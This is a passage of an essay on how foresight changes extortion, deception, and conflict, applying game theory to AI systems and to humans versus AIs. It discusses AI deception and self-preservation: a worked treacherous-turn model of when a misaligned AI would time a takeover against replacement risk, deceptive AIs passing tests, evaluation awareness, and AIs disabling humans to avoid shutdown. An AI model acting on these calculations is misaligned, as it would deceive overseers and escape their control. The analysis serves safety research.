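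The partner can still decide how large the two surpluses are. If it always defects, both players end up with 1. If it always cooperates, the planner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the scores are 3.73 for the planner and 1.91 for the partner. An evolutionary player therefore climbs towards full cooperation, and every step that helps it helps the planner three times as much. A longer memory doesn't help the partner escape, as Press and Dyson prove. Their formula gives these scores against a fully cooperative partner:

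| Extortion factor | Planner | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| no limit | 4.33 | 1.00 |

An extortioner can demand only so much, because a partner that earns barely more than the 1 point a round it would get from permanent defection has almost no reason to cooperate. The victim gains 0.91 points a round compared with permanent defection, unlike the subordinate in Perry and Gavrilets's model, who worked at a loss, but it earns 1.09 points less than it would under full cooperation. Successful extortion therefore counts as a win-win outcome if the baseline is permanent defection.

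### Why extorters fail in large populations

Extortion works best on a partner that has nobody else to play with. In a population, successful extorters multiply and start to meet one another, and two extorters earn only 1 point each. Adami and Hintze (2013) conclude in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that extortion is not evolutionarily stable.

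For example, take a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. Against the factor-3 extorter, the long-run averages are:

| Average payoff to | against an extorter | against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| an extorter | 1 | 2.36 |
| win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 3 |

The extorter outscores win-stay, lose-shift whenever the two meet. But against either strategy, a win-stay, lose-shift player earns more than an extorter would against the same opponent, so selection eliminates the extorters however common they are at first.

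Extorters could avoid this fate by recognising each other. Adami and Hintze study a coercive strategy, which sets its opponent's score at 2, and let its players cooperate with anyone who carries the same tag. Against constant defectors, the tagged players win if they initially make up more than 20% of the population. If their rivals can also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, that threshold rises to 69%. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be short-lived, because rivals can evolve to imitate the tag. Copies of one AI model might recognise each other more reliably, and could then cooperate among themselves while exploiting everyone else.

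Extorters can also help cooperation get started. Win-stay, lose-shift does badly among constant defectors because it keeps trying to cooperate with them. Extorters earn as much as the defectors do, so they can spread among the defectors by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extorters. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extorters helped cooperation start this way but were never the most common type. Selection favoured them only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a single opponent matters more than earning a high score.

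Extorters do better when two separate populations play each other, such as animals and the microbes living inside them, because extorters then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues found that the population that evolved more slowly could extort the faster one, taking over 90% of the surplus in one simulation. Blind selection can therefore produce extortion too, when one population happens to evolve more slowly than the other. The extorting side only has to hold its behaviour steady while the other side adapts, which a planner can do deliberately with any partner that learns.

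Stewart and Plotkin, whose simulated populations evolved from extortion to generosity, also give a formula for when generosity fails. When a partner departs from full cooperation, a generous player accepts a larger loss than the partner does. If payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction, selection can't replace a generous zero-determinant strategy in a population of *N* as long as the partner's loss is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) of the generous player's. In a large population, this is about one half. When simulated populations could use any strategy that remembers one round, they spent over 100 times as long near these generous strategies as chance would predict. In a population of three the required fraction is 4/5, and in a population of two it is 1, so no generous strategy can meet it.

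Two superintelligences couldn't rely on selection to remove extortion, because selection between two individuals rewards only doing better than the other. They might avoid extortion anyway, because a planner that cares about its own total has a reason to prefer 3 points each to winning with 2.36.

### When both sides can predict

A partner with a theory of mind can refuse to cooperate until the extorter offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing.

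Suppose the partner defects until one side gives in, so both earn 1 a round during the dispute. If the extorter gives in, each earns 3 a round from then on. If the partner gives in, the extorter earns 3.73 and the partner 1.91. Ignoring any discount on the future, the partner earns more by holding out than by giving in at the start if the extorter yields before 55% of their rounds have passed. The extorter earns more by holding out than by offering fair terms at the start only if the partner yields within the first 27%. The partner can therefore hold out about twice as long as the extorter and still gain if the other side yields.

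An extorter that cannot change its strategy removes this advantage. Press and Dyson say it has "gone to lunch", and a partner that keeps refusing loses 0.91 points a round without changing the extorter's strategy. If both sides refuse to yield, they may end up in what *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) describes as a long ultimatum game, with very low scores for both unless they eventually reach a fair division. More hopefully, Press and Dyson also describe another zero-determinant strategy, which lets a player fix its partner's score anywhere from 1 to 3. Two informed players could agree to set each other's score at 3, and neither could then raise its own score by defecting.

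A fixed strategy can also defend against an extorter that adapts. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, against which extortion lowers the extorter's own payoff. An extorter that adapts to raise its payoff therefore moves towards fairness. The unbending player doesn't have to understand the extorter, but someone has to choose its strategy in advance.

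People resist extortion when they think a person is behind it. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) paired 256 students with computer programs that played either a factor-3 extortion strategy or a generous one. When students knew they faced a computer and played 500 rounds, extortion earned the program 2.94 a round and generosity earned it 2.26. These students cooperated with the extorter in 56% of the first 100 rounds and 76% of the last 100. When students didn't know they faced a computer, generosity earned more. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two strategies earned about the same. Extortion won only when students had long experience with a partner that clearly wouldn't respond to protest.

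A player can also refuse extortion because it lacks foresight. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open language models against extorters. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, mostly ended near mutual defection, as a tough bargainer might, but their written reasoning often covered the payoffs of only one round. The other models behaved much the same towards extorters as towards generous partners, and one cooperated more with the extorters. All five models are far weaker than the best current ones, so the results are poor evidence about how a superintelligence would respond.

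### Learners that anticipate learning

Press and Dyson's extorter waits for its partner to adapt. A more active planner can predict how its own behaviour will change what the partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a learning rule, LOLA, that does this. An ordinary, or naive, learner adjusts its strategy to earn more against its partner's present strategy, while a LOLA learner targets the strategy its partner will have after one more step of learning.

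Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other side 3. The partner, a naive learner, helps with probability *y*, and the planner helps with probability *ry*, so *r* is the share of help the planner returns. On average, the planner gains 3*y* − *ry* points and the partner gains 3*ry* − *y*. The partner learns to help more whenever *r* is above one third.

If the planner ignores this learning, it sees only that returning help lowers its earnings, at a rate of *y* for each unit of *r*. It therefore returns less and less, the partner stops helping, and both get 0. LOLA adds a term for the partner's next step. If the size of that step is η, the planner's earnings now change at the rate

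−*y* + 3η(3 − *r*)

With *y* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and η = 0.1, this is −0.2 + 0.75 = 0.55, so the planner returns more help and the partner learns to give more. Once the partner helps often, the first term outweighs the second and the planner cuts back. If both learn in small steps, they settle at *r* = 1/3 and *y* = 0.8. The planner then earns 2.13 and the partner earns 0, while each would earn 2 if both always helped. By anticipating the partner's learning, the planner starts the cooperation and then takes all of the partner's gain.

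When both sides use LOLA, the results are better. Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA learners learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two naive learners usually end up defecting. LOLA also earned more than naive learners and had the highest average score in a tournament of learning methods.

LOLA assumes that its partner is naive, so its prediction is wrong when the partner also uses LOLA. According to *COLA* (2022), this can make LOLA agents "arrogant", meaning that each tries to shape the other without allowing for the other's attempt to do the same. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) that looking further ahead can make this worse. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few steps of each other's learning, but when they simulated many steps, each tried to extort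 the other and both scored poorly.

Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents that infer from a long record of play how a partner is learning. These agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, but only if they had trained with both kinds of partner. They learned from naive partners that they could change another agent's behaviour, and from partners like themselves that extortion would fail. Groups without naive learners remained in mutual defection. Superintelligences that learned only by playing one another might also get stuck defecting, unless they could talk or sign contracts.

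In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea with copies of a small language model. One copy, the shaper, trained on whole series of games, so it could see its partner's behaviour change. The other, the naive copy, updated after every game. The games included the stag hunt, in which hunting stag pays the most but only if both players do it, while hunting hare pays less but is safe.

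| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's partner ended up with less than the 1 point it could have earned by always defecting. This is worse for the partner than zero-determinant extortion, which always leaves a well-adapted victim with at least 1 point. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest.

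In the stag hunt, the same method moved both players out of a poor equilibrium, because the shaper could reach its own best outcome only if its partner did too. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, its partner's score rose from 1 to 2.86. The shaper had the same ability to influence the learner in each case, and the payoffs determined whether the learner gained or lost. Newer methods, including the one in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), also work with more than two agents.

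### Deception with and without a plan

Extortion can work even when the victim understands what is happening, but deception depends on a false belief or a mistaken response. Natural selection has produced many forms of deception. Harmless hoverflies look like wasps, and cuckoos lay eggs that resemble the eggs of the birds that will raise their young. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males of other species, then eat the males that approach.

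Selection builds these tricks slowly, and only from variants that already work to some extent. A cuckoo lineage whose eggs match one host species can't produce a different egg the first time it meets another host. Victims also evolve defences. Mimicry becomes less effective as mimics become common, because predators do better to attack "wasps" when most of them turn out to be harmless.

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* deceive other spiders by plucking their webs, trying different signals until one brings the owner within reach. A superintelligence could design a lie for a particular victim, predict how the victim would check it, and prepare the evidence in advance. It could also behave honestly for years because it expected a single deception to be worth more later. It could take all these steps without a selection process rewarding any of them.

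### When to stop cooperating

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI whose goals conflict with ours would have a reason to cooperate while it was weak and to strike once it was strong enough to win. He called this change in the AI's behaviour, with no change in its goals, a *treacherous turn*.

The AI has to decide when to stop cooperating. Suppose it gets 1 unit of value for each year of good behaviour, 100 for a successful takeover and 0 for a failed one. Its chance of success rises each year from 10% to 30%, 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and then 97%. Each year it waits, there is a 5% chance that its developers replace or retrain it, and it then gets nothing more. Waiting one year before acting is therefore worth 1 + 0.95 × 100 × next year's chance of success.

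| Chance of success now | Value of acting now | Value of waiting a year, 5% risk | Value of waiting a year, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29.5 | 22 |
| 30% | 30 | 58 | 43 |
| 60% | 60 | 77 | 57 |
| 80% | 80 | 86.5 | 64 |
| 90% | 90 | 91.3 | 67.5 |
| 95% | 95 | 93.2 | 68.9 |

With a 5% risk of replacement, the AI behaves well until its chance of success is 95%. With a 30% risk, it acts once that chance reaches 60%, so its attempt is much more likely to fail. An AI with the same goals but no foresight would compare 10 with 1 and act in the first year, when the attempt fails nine times out of ten. Foresight makes such an AI safer at first because it waits, but more dangerous later because its attempt is more likely to succeed.

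Rewarding cooperation can prevent a takeover attempt altogether. With a 5% risk of replacement each year, behaving well indefinitely is worth 20 times the yearly reward. If that reward were more than 5, the AI would do better to cooperate even if a takeover were certain to succeed.

The argument applies only to an AI that already has conflicting goals, keeps them throughout its training and can judge its own chances well. It doesn't show how common such systems would be, but it explains why developers might find it hard to tell whether they have built one.

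### Why good behaviour may prove nothing

Suppose 90% of the AI systems that a developer might produce are honest and 10% are deceptive, and that honest systems pass every test. If deceptive systems pass each test with probability *g*, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is honest after it has passed *n* tests:

0.9/(0.9 + 0.1*g*ⁿ)

If deceptive systems are careless and pass each test half the time, five passes raise the chance that a system is not deceptive from 90% to 99.7%. If deceptive systems always pass, the chance stays at 90% however many tests there are, because both kinds of system behave identically in the tests.

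A perfect test record can be evidence that a system is deceptive. Suppose honest systems make innocent mistakes and pass each test 98% of the time, while deceptive ones are more careful and pass 99.9% of the time. If we start out 90% confident that a system is honest, 100 passes in a row should lower our confidence to 57%.

Only situations in which the two kinds would act differently provide useful evidence. One method is to offer the AI a fake opportunity to take over. A deceptive AI that suspects a trap will not act, but the same suspicion may also stop it from acting on a real opportunity. In the example with a 5% risk of replacement, behaving well indefinitely is worth 20. If the AI would win a real takeover 95% of the time but could never be sure that an opportunity was real, it should act only if it thought the chance that the opportunity was real was above 21%. Current AI models sometimes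 recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so good results in such tests are less reassuring.

### What can make honesty pay

Capable agents also have reasons to be honest with each other. If both expect lies, neither believes what the other says, and they miss every deal that depends on information only one of them has. An honest agent therefore gains by finding a signal that a dishonest one would not send.

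One way to prevent deception is to use a signal that deceivers lose more by sending than honest agents do. Suppose any agent gains 10 points from being trusted, and sending the signal loses an honest agent 4 points and a deceiver 12. Honest agents would gain 6 points overall and deceivers would lose 2, so only honest agents send it. Natural selection has produced signals like this without foresight. For example, some gazelles leap high when they see a predator. Weak gazelles can't do this as well, so the predator can avoid chasing a gazelle it is unlikely to catch.

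An AI might send such a signal by giving up the resources it would need to seize power. That would be a small loss if it never intended to use them, but would ruin a deceiver's plan. The signal fails if the AI can secretly replace what it gave up, so the other side must be able to verify the loss.

Inspection can deter lying even if it misses some lies. If a successful lie gains 5 and a discovered one loses 20, honesty is the better choice once the chance of discovery is above one in five. A takeover is harder to deter because success is worth so much. In the earlier example, good behaviour was worth 20 and a successful takeover 100, so if the takeover would succeed unless exposed, inspection deters it only if it would expose the plan more than 80% of the time.

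Reputation discourages lying when many future partners will hear about the lie. The small reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when told that future partners would see their choice. When told that their choice was private, they sometimes defected more against partners with the best possible reputation than against those with the next best. Jung and colleagues interpreted this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when nobody else would find out.

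## How foresight leads to preventive attack and races to commit

Two parties can be honest with each other, agree about who is stronger, and both dislike war, yet fight because one expects to grow weaker. An agent that couldn't look ahead wouldn't have this motive. Political scientists have worked out when this happens between states, and several writers on AI have applied their results to advanced AI systems.

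### The bargaining range

War destroys some of what the two sides could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders don't avoid this loss by agreeing in advance on a division that reflects their chances of winning.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, and A would win a war for all of it with probability *p*. Whoever wins, fighting destroys value worth *c*A to A and *c*B to B. War is then worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. If they instead agree that A gets a share *x* and B gets the rest, A does better than by fighting when *x* is above *p* − *c*A, and B does better when *x* is below *p* + *c*B. Every share between these limits is a win-win compared with war. These shares form the bargaining range, and its width is *c*A + *c*B, the total value the war would destroy.

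In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and war would cost each side $20. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. As long as war costs something and neither side likes gambling for its own sake, there is a split that both prefer to war. The puzzle is why rational sides would fail to agree on one.

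### Hidden strength

Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over $100, and each would have a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war. War would cost A $10. It would cost B either $10 or $40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can make one final demand, and B will concede up to $60 if its cost is low and up to $90 if its cost is high. If A demands $60, it gets $60 for certain. If it demands $90, it has a 50% chance of getting $90 and a 50% chance of a war worth $40 to it on average, for an expected $65. A therefore demands $90 and accepts a 50% chance of war.

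B can't prevent this by saying it would lose little by fighting, because it would say the same if it would lose a lot. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking, partly because it makes war more likely.

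A state that proves it has an advantage can also lose that advantage by revealing it. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. To correct the Russians' estimate, Japan would have had to disclose plans that might have failed once the Russians knew them.

Superintelligences might solve this problem better than governments do. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from a 2022 series by Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, suggests that two AIs could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. An AI could also agree to reveal its strength on condition that the other side doesn't exploit any weakness it discovers. The two could then settle the dispute by a lottery that gives each side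 the same chance of winning as a war would.

Clifton doubts that this would always work. An AI that stopped to make itself easier to inspect might fall behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they could prove anything about their intentions. Even very advanced civilisations might be so complex that the only way to learn how they would respond to a threat was to run simulations that need a lot of computing power. Greater intelligence should reduce the number of wars that start this way, but early systems may be little better than people at avoiding them.

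### Prizes that cannot be divided

A throne or a holy site can't be divided. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or a concession on another issue. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that a war over an indivisible prize is a wasteful lottery. If A would win 60% of the time and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize's value, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, while a peaceful draw with the same odds is worth 0.6 and 0.4. But whoever loses the draw can still fight. Superintelligences that could bind themselves to accept the result would not need to fight over the prize.

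### When power is about to shift

Suppose A and B share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.3 later. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on.

If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. B will be stronger in the second period and will leave A only what A could get by fighting then, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

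| | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Peace, if B sets the later terms | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Peace, if B could promise A 0.4 later | 1.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Both would prefer the arrangement in the last row to war. But in the second period B can cut A's share to 0.2, and A will do no better by fighting. A foresees this, so it doesn't believe B's promise. As Fearon explains, the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. Neither side has misjudged the other, and A need not fear that B will ever attack.

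The example assumes that both sides know all the figures and value the two periods equally. It also assumes that B can't slow its own growth, or borrow from elsewhere to pay A more than the whole first-period prize. The most important assumption is that B sets the terms in the second period. If A set them, it would demand 0.4, the most B would concede without fighting, and would do better by waiting.

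Powell gives a condition under which peace fails however the parties bargain. Let *M*A and *M*B be what each side can secure by fighting, *V* the value of everything there is to divide from now on, and δ the weight that the parties give to the next period. If B is the side that is growing stronger, they fight when

δ*M*B(next period) − *M*B(now) > *V* − [*M*A(now) + *M*B(now)]

The left side measures how fast B's power is growing, and the right side is what the two save by avoiding war. In the example, B's value for war rises by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, which is less than the 0.2 saved by peace. The condition therefore doesn't hold, which is why the outcome depends on who sets the later terms. If A's chance of winning were going to fall to 0.1, B's value for war would rise by 0.3, and A would attack no matter who set the later terms.

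The prize may itself be a source of power. If AI systems bargain over computing hardware, for example, whoever gets more of it may be stronger in the next round. In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon showed that this need not cause war if each concession changes the balance only slightly, because the parties can adjust gradually. Powell adds that war becomes unavoidable between very patient parties when a single concession would sharply shift the odds of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, that shift has to be at least 11 percentage points.

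A stable balance of power can also lead to an attack if it is expensive to maintain. Suppose a state's territory yields 10 a year and deterring its neighbour takes 4 of that, leaving 6. If war gave the state a 70% chance of eliminating the neighbour and no longer needing an army, it would leave the state an average of 7 a year, before counting the damage. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

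### What blind selection does instead

In the two-period example, A attacks only because it cares about the second period. If it counted only the first, it would keep the peace, since fighting yields 0.6 and peace yields as much as 1. Attack becomes the better choice only when A gives the second period more than 80% of the weight of the first. Patience therefore makes war more attractive here, although it supports cooperation in repeated games.

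Planning further ahead can make attacking worthwhile even when the attacker will probably lose. Suppose there are ten periods, and A's chance of winning is 40% now and 30% in every later period. Attacking now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 = 3.9 to A. If B again sets the later terms, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.3 × 9 − 0.1 = 3.6.

Groups of male chimpanzees patrol the edges of their territory and sometimes kill a neighbour they find alone. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham attributes this lethal raiding to an imbalance of power. When many attack one, the attackers run little risk, and weakening a neighbouring community may later bring them more land, food or mates. In recorded killings, attackers have typically outnumbered the victim by about eight to one. At Ngogo in Uganda, one community killed many of its neighbours over a decade and then enlarged its territory by about a fifth.

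If raiders leave more offspring on average, selection can favour a tendency to attack when they greatly outnumber their opponents. The chimpanzees only have to judge how many are present on each side, not predict which community will be stronger in ten years. This tendency wouldn't by itself lead them to attack an equally strong group because it is growing.

Selection can produce something like preventive attack when the same threat recurs in every generation. The first new queen to emerge in a honeybee colony often stings her rivals to death while they are still in their cells. She doesn't have to foresee what they would do, because selection has favoured queens that behave this way. A planner can also attack in response to a threat that has never arisen, such as a rival's new technology.

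Foresight also gives the growing side a reason to prevent the attack. In the two-period example, B could limit its growth so that A's later chance of winning stayed just above 0.4. A would then do better by waiting, and B would get almost 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. European powers that gained territory sometimes did something similar by compensating their rivals. Superintelligences might do it more reliably if they could verify each other's strength and bind themselves to a limit.

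### The advantage of striking first

Fearon illustrates another kind of commitment problem with two gunfighters. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1, each would lose 0.1 by fighting, and whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time. Each side can then get 0.55 on average by striking first, and no division gives both that much. If the first attacker won only 55% of the time, each would need just 0.45, and an even split would be stable. In general, no peaceful division is stable if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

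Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often enough to cause war. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, but they had been living at peace with the same weapons. A smaller advantage can still narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. Powell treats the first-strike problem as another form of shifting power, because a side that holds back gives its rival the chance to attack first.

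Superintelligences might gain more than states do from striking first, if an attack on a rival's computers could succeed within seconds. But they might also be harder to disarm, since software can keep copies of itself in many places. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

### Commitment races

Binding promises would solve the problems of shifting power, surprise attack and indivisible prizes. But the ability to make them also lets an agent commit to greedy demands. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought their commitments through.

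He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the victim to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has a strong enough reputation to protect. In Chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it happen. The outcome therefore depends on who learns of whose commitment before choosing, not just on who commits first.

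With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a driver who dares alone gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they lose 9 each. Suppose two agents would both swerve if neither bound itself, and each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is about to bind itself to dare. For each agent, binding itself is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. So both bind themselves and lose 9 each. Each would have waited if it had put the chance above one in six.

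Reasonable agents can end up in the same trap. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish anyone who makes an unfair demand but have different ideas of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

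Suppose B can gain 10 as long as A gains no more than 5, and each further point for A reduces B's gain by 2. The most either could gain is 10. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each 6.67. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, no deal satisfies both, so each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might not avoid this problem, because each agent gains influence by committing early and so may commit before it is wise enough to foresee the consequences. He adds that an AI might find it much easier than a person to make an irrevocable threat, since it could alter its own code. He doesn't show that such races would be common, and he says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. His argument is strongest for systems that learn to rewrite themselves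 before they learn to bargain.

One remedy is to make commitments conditional, so that incompatible demands lead to another round of bargaining before any fight. The safe Pareto improvements described earlier are a version of this. Another remedy is a waiting period in which either side can withdraw its commitment after seeing the other's, though this fails if either side can secretly bind itself outside the procedure.

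DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), the newest model of the problem, doesn't assume that agents predict each other correctly. Its agents can commit partially and decide the rest after learning more. An agent can also refuse to learn about the other's commitments. If B can't learn that A has locked in a demand, the demand can't influence B, so A has less reason to lock it in. But A might also refuse to learn about B's commitments, and the two could then commit to incompatible demands without either knowing what the other has demanded.

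Clifton warns that making AIs better at commitment would help them keep peaceful agreements, but could also encourage them to make threats that they then had to carry out. He suggests that developers decide in advance what kinds of commitment an AI should be allowed to consider, especially while it is inexperienced.

He also suggests avoiding training methods that produce spite, such as rewarding an AI for beating others instead of for doing well. Suppose each side counts a point lost by the other as half a point gained for itself. If war does 0.1 of damage to each side, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07. If each cares as much about the other's losses as about its own gains, the range disappears, and the two might see no reason to avoid a war that damaged them equally.

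### War between humans and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to people and AIs. They consider AIs that have goals their developers didn't intend, can plan, and are roughly as powerful as people. A developer that finds such an AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the law will support the developer. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to disable humans first, which gives humans another reason to act quickly.

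Their payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma used here, multiplied by a thousand, with attack in place of defection. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it if it already expects to be shut down. A promise never to shut it down isn't credible, because humans might break the promise as AIs became more capable. A contract not to attack fails too, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

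Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade work for computing power, in deals small enough for ordinary courts to enforce. Peace would become more valuable because an attack would end all future trade. If trade raised each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3,000 to 7,000, peace would be worth more than a surprise attack, which yields 5,000.

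Peace would then be an equilibrium, but so would mutual attack, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The proposal makes trust less risky, but each side still needs some. Each should keep the peace only if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in three. If trade added 10,000, a chance of more than one in nine would be enough.

Trade also doesn't remove the problem of shifting power. In the two-period example, A loses 0.1 by waiting, and gains from trade in the first period could make up for that. But A can't count on gains in the second period if B will then be strong enough to dictate the terms.

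In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein expects such shifts in power to be unusually large between humans and AIs, because new hardware, more data or self-improvement could make AIs much stronger in a short time. He also expects the two sides to misjudge each other, since people find it hard to measure what an AI can do and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. Fighting might be hard to limit once it began, because AIs may have no equivalent of the cities and prisoners that human enemies can agree to spare.

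Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities more carefully, limiting how fast they grow, and designing AIs that analyse information much as people do. He also suggests giving AIs territory or a role in democratic government. Limiting growth addresses preventive attack most directly, but competing AI companies or governments would have to keep to the limit, so they would face a commitment problem of their own.

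Goldstein's argument in *Will AI and humanity go to war* concerns AIs of roughly human power. A commenter on the paper's online introduction objects that an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein himself excludes AIs that are far stronger than people, comparing that case to a person stepping on an anthill. In the bargaining model, such an AI has little reason to compromise. If it had a 99% chance of winning and its losses from fighting equaled only 0.1% of the value in dispute, it would prefer war to any settlement that left humans more than 1.1% of that value.

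## When the strong would rather take than trade, and whom a deal leaves out

Salib and Goldstein's proposal for AI rights relies on the fact that an attack would end all future trade. But trade protects the weak party only if the strong party gains more from trading than from seizing the weak party's resources.

### Trade against seizure

Suppose a strong party gains 2 a period by trading with a weak one. If it seized the weak party's land, energy and computers, it could make 5 a period from them. It gives each period 0.9 of the weight of the one before. Trade is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and seizure is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 minus whatever the seizure costs. Seizure pays if it costs less than 30. With *t* for the gain from trade, *s* for the yield of the seized resources and δ for the weight on the next period, seizure pays when its cost is below

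(*s* − *t*)/(1 − δ)

If the strong party loses 10 in seizing the resources, it gains 40 overall, compared with 20 from trade. Trade would be better if it brought more than 4 a period, or if it started at 2 and grew by at least 5.6% a period while the seized resources still yielded 5. The strong party would also do better to trade if its chance of winning was below 60%, or if the weak party could destroy more than 40% of its own property before losing it. Salib and Goldstein mention retreating armies that burn their crops, and suggest that people might build an automatic system to destroy things an AI would want if it ever took over. Such a system would deter an AI only if the AI believed it would work, and it could go off by mistake.

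Patience makes seizure more attractive, as it does preventive attack. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss needed to deter seizure rises from 30 to 300, because seized resources, like trade, keep yielding returns. Patience favours trade only when the prize is a single lump. A lump of 50 would be worth less than trade to any party with δ above 0.96.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a surprise attack yields 5,000 once and each enforceable trade yields 3, so trade overtakes attack after 1,667 trades. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but it can also make any number of trades insufficient. If each trade counts for 0.9 of the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 30. If the 0.9 applies to each year instead, 167 trades a year are enough to beat the attack. Their argument therefore suits parties that trade often,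 and is weak for an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon.

### What comparative advantage proves

Hopes for trade with a superintelligence often rest on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), explains the principle with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 10 hours to make 15 buns. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

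This compares trade with isolation but not with conquest. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If taking Sylvania's fields would save it three hours, and conquering them would take less than two, Freedonia would do better to take them than to trade.

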